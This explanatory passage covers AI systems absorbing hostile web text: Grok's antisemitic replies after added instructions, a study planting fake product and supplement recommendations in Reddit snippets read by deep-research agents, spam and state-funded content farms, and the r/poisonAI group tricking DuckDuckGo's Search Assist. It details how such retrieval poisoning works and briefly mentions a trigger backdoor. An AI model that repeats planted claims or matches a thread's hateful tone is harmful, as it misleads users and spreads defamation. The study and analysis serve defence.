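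xAI published an explanation a few days later, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the language model had added a set of outdated instructions to what the model read before each reply. xAI tested different versions of the instructions to find out which lines caused the trouble. It blamed three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

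If a thread on X contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to continue in the same tone instead of refusing. Other users' posts therefore affected its replies, but only as context. xAI switched the chatbot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, after roughly 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been online.

According to xAI, this was not data poisoning, because nobody had trained the model on the hateful posts. The company said the cause was independent of the language model and no other service using the model was affected. It deleted the instructions, then tested Grok on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the abuse. If the model had learned the abuse, xAI would have had to retrain it or restore an earlier copy.

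The explanation is plausible, but it comes entirely from xAI. The company's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), was less clear. xAI said that X's users helped it find places "where training could be improved", which could suggest that training was at fault. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, but this doesn't explain the unprompted remarks.

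Axios also quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used one of the offending phrases hundreds of times and that this was not new. If Grok had used the phrase before the evening of 7 July, the added instructions can't be the whole cause. Training also matters because it affects whether a model can write antisemitic remarks and whether it refuses to. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to match the tone of a hateful thread.

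xAI told the public much more than Microsoft had about Tay. It listed the added instructions and published Grok's new ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that these told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and posts on X are biased. This should make Grok less likely to copy a thread's opinions, but it also means that Grok relies more on whatever opinions it picked up in training.

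### Reddit comments in AI search

Trolls could affect Grok's replies in a thread without knowing how it worked. To reach people outside that thread, someone can post text where an assistant is likely to retrieve it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell study by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), examines this method. 404 Media covered the study in June 2026 in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

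They studied deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. They gave three freely available agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where the public can post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The same pages kept coming up. One agent found the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

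For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the public page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and inserted about 13 words into the page's short summary to recommend a product or business that didn't exist. They posted nothing on the page itself. In one case, the agent then recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas, alongside real ones, and cited a Reddit thread as its source.

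The results with one altered page were as follows:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report then named the invented product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Share of all reports that named it | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38–51% of reports, but that range comes from the second row, which covers only cases where the agent found the page. The invented product appeared in 22–37% of all reports.

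In another test, the agents read full Reddit threads instead of short summaries. The planted text was at the end and made up less than 4% of what the agent read. With three altered pages per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invented product. None of the agents filtered the text within a page, so a single planted comment could get through along with a thousand words of ordinary discussion.

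Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial assistant, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"), therefore goes further than the experiment. The researchers could only count the sources cited in finished reports from two commercial agents. Sites open to public posts supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. This gives more reason to worry about Google's agent, although OpenAI's may have read such pages without citing them.

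The paper also covers a riskier subject, medical supplements. Moderators of a Reddit group on supplements had noticed people planting text for AI systems to find. Zhang and colleagues planted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist and sent one agent 460 questions about supplements. The agent found the planted text when answering 99 of the questions and named the compound in 46 of its reports, or 10% of the total.

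### Why the planted text is hard to filter

An agent can avoid these comments by ignoring every site where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking eight large sites in Co-STORM, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers say that blocking still makes reports worse because users lose first-hand experience that official pages lack, and that the score measures this loss poorly. They may be right, but the measured drop was very small and might be worth accepting for questions about medicines. Blocking also misses small forums and any websites the attacker sets up.

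Filters for unnatural text did badly because the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than real comments, so a filter would have removed the wrong ones. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

Toxicity classifiers wouldn't catch these advertisements or a planted rumour written in neutral language, but they should do better against insults. The study didn't test hostile text, so it doesn't show how often an agent would repeat an insult or a prejudiced claim about a group.

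### The web as a store of replies

Like Cleverbot and SimSimi, an assistant that searches the web draws on text supplied by strangers. According to Antipov's summary of the study, models often evaluate text by its similarity to the question rather than by the reliability of its source. Older retrieval-based chatbots had the same weakness, which affected them most on rare subjects.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with the reporter in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's, were repeating the claim. They had almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because a day is very little time to collect the page, train a model on it and release the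 model. They probably found nothing to contradict it, just as SimSimi had no other reply to a schoolgirl's name.

Unlike the old chatbots, an assistant writes its own reply and can ignore what it finds. Once they had retrieved the planted text, the three research agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues think the model may be more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. A safety-trained assistant might similarly refuse to repeat an insult that SimSimi would have passed on word for word. A false accusation in calm language could be more dangerous, because the assistant may summarise it in its own words and make it sound more credible.

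Poisoned web text is also harder to clean up. SimSimi's developer could delete an insult from its own database, but OpenAI can only block a Reddit page or wait for a moderator to remove the comment. But when an assistant cites its sources, a careful reader can see that a claim came from a single anonymous post, which SimSimi's users had no way of knowing.

In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs describes how companies selling peptides and hormone treatments plant mentions of their products in the Reddit group r/biohackers. Some use accounts with long, ordinary-looking histories, and others pay real people to post. The moderators limited these subjects to weekly threads, which also restricts honest members. According to Kumari, Reddit says its newer moderation systems increasingly identify such coordinated campaigns before they gain visibility, and that it detects about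 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

Planted text can also be political. Columbia Journalism Review describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government, apparently to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. If it worked, users would get biased replies that cite respectable-looking sources. The amount of text published doesn't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

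### The movement to poison AI

Other people plant false text as a protest. The best-known group is r/poisonAI on Reddit, which AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls "r/poison". It started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group wants to show how readily these systems present falsehoods as fact. In Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the anonymous founder gives hatred of generative AI as the reason for creating the group.

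Others in the movement have the more practical aim of making AI models so unreliable that companies stop collecting creative work without permission, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes an image harder for a model to learn from through changes people hardly notice.

The group's clearest success came in June 2026, when members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance infected him. Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, then told users this was true. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* notes that the answer cited a fake local news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo confirmed that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature and corrected the answer.

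This was poisoning through search, not training. The answer cited web pages and appeared in the same month as the posts. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* reports that DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Google and OpenAI, so it could hardly have corrected the answer by retraining them. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the answer to poisoned training data, but the entry's text is AI-generated.

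In *When the Internet Lies to AI*, the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand says Search Assist relied on Reddit posts, the fake news site and unrelated content. According to Exame, he said the model had not invented anything and may have been working correctly. It had summarised false material without properly assessing its reliability.

A second claimed success is weaker. Members invented a "Dr. Poi Sonai", whose name sounds like "Doctor Poison AI". When Exame searched for him on Google in August, Google's system had picked up the invention, but its AI answer described him as a fictional character and an internet meme. The answer also cited an irrelevant site for booking doctors.

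Neither case shows that the group has changed a model's weights. To find out, somebody would have to ask a new model about one of the group's stories in a fresh chat with web search off, and nobody appears to have published such a test. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and check their training data, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph.

The backdoor planted with 250 documents used a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the data. The group's story about Trump and rabies is probably harder to plant, because a huge amount of other text mentions Trump and contradicts it. Dr. Poi Sonai is a better candidate, since the only text about him comes from people who are in on the joke. A developer can also leave the group out of its training data, because the group's name makes its purpose obvious, though copies on other sites would be harder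 to find.

Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that attacks like these are "pretty effective" and need little material on a subject. He said they work much like the campaigns companies run to get their brands into AI answers. He may be right about search, where a few pages can be enough, but the DuckDuckGo case isn't evidence of what a model learns in training.

TechRadar mainly objects that poisoning harms people outside the dispute. Critics of AI already complain about false answers, and the movement deliberately adds more. Systems for hospitals and banks may be at greater risk than ChatGPT, because their developers often use narrower data and fewer security checks. Members could reply that a ridiculous story exposes a weakness that advertisers and propagandists already quietly exploit. This is a fair defence of the rabies story, which few people would have believed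 for long, but a poor defence of false medical advice.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonAI because the group is clearly satire. The satire is clear on the group's page, but not to someone who reads only an assistant's summary. The false report of the president's death was easy for DuckDuckGo to correct because journalists noticed it. If trolls used the same method to spread a rumour about a private person, she might have to find and report the answer herself.
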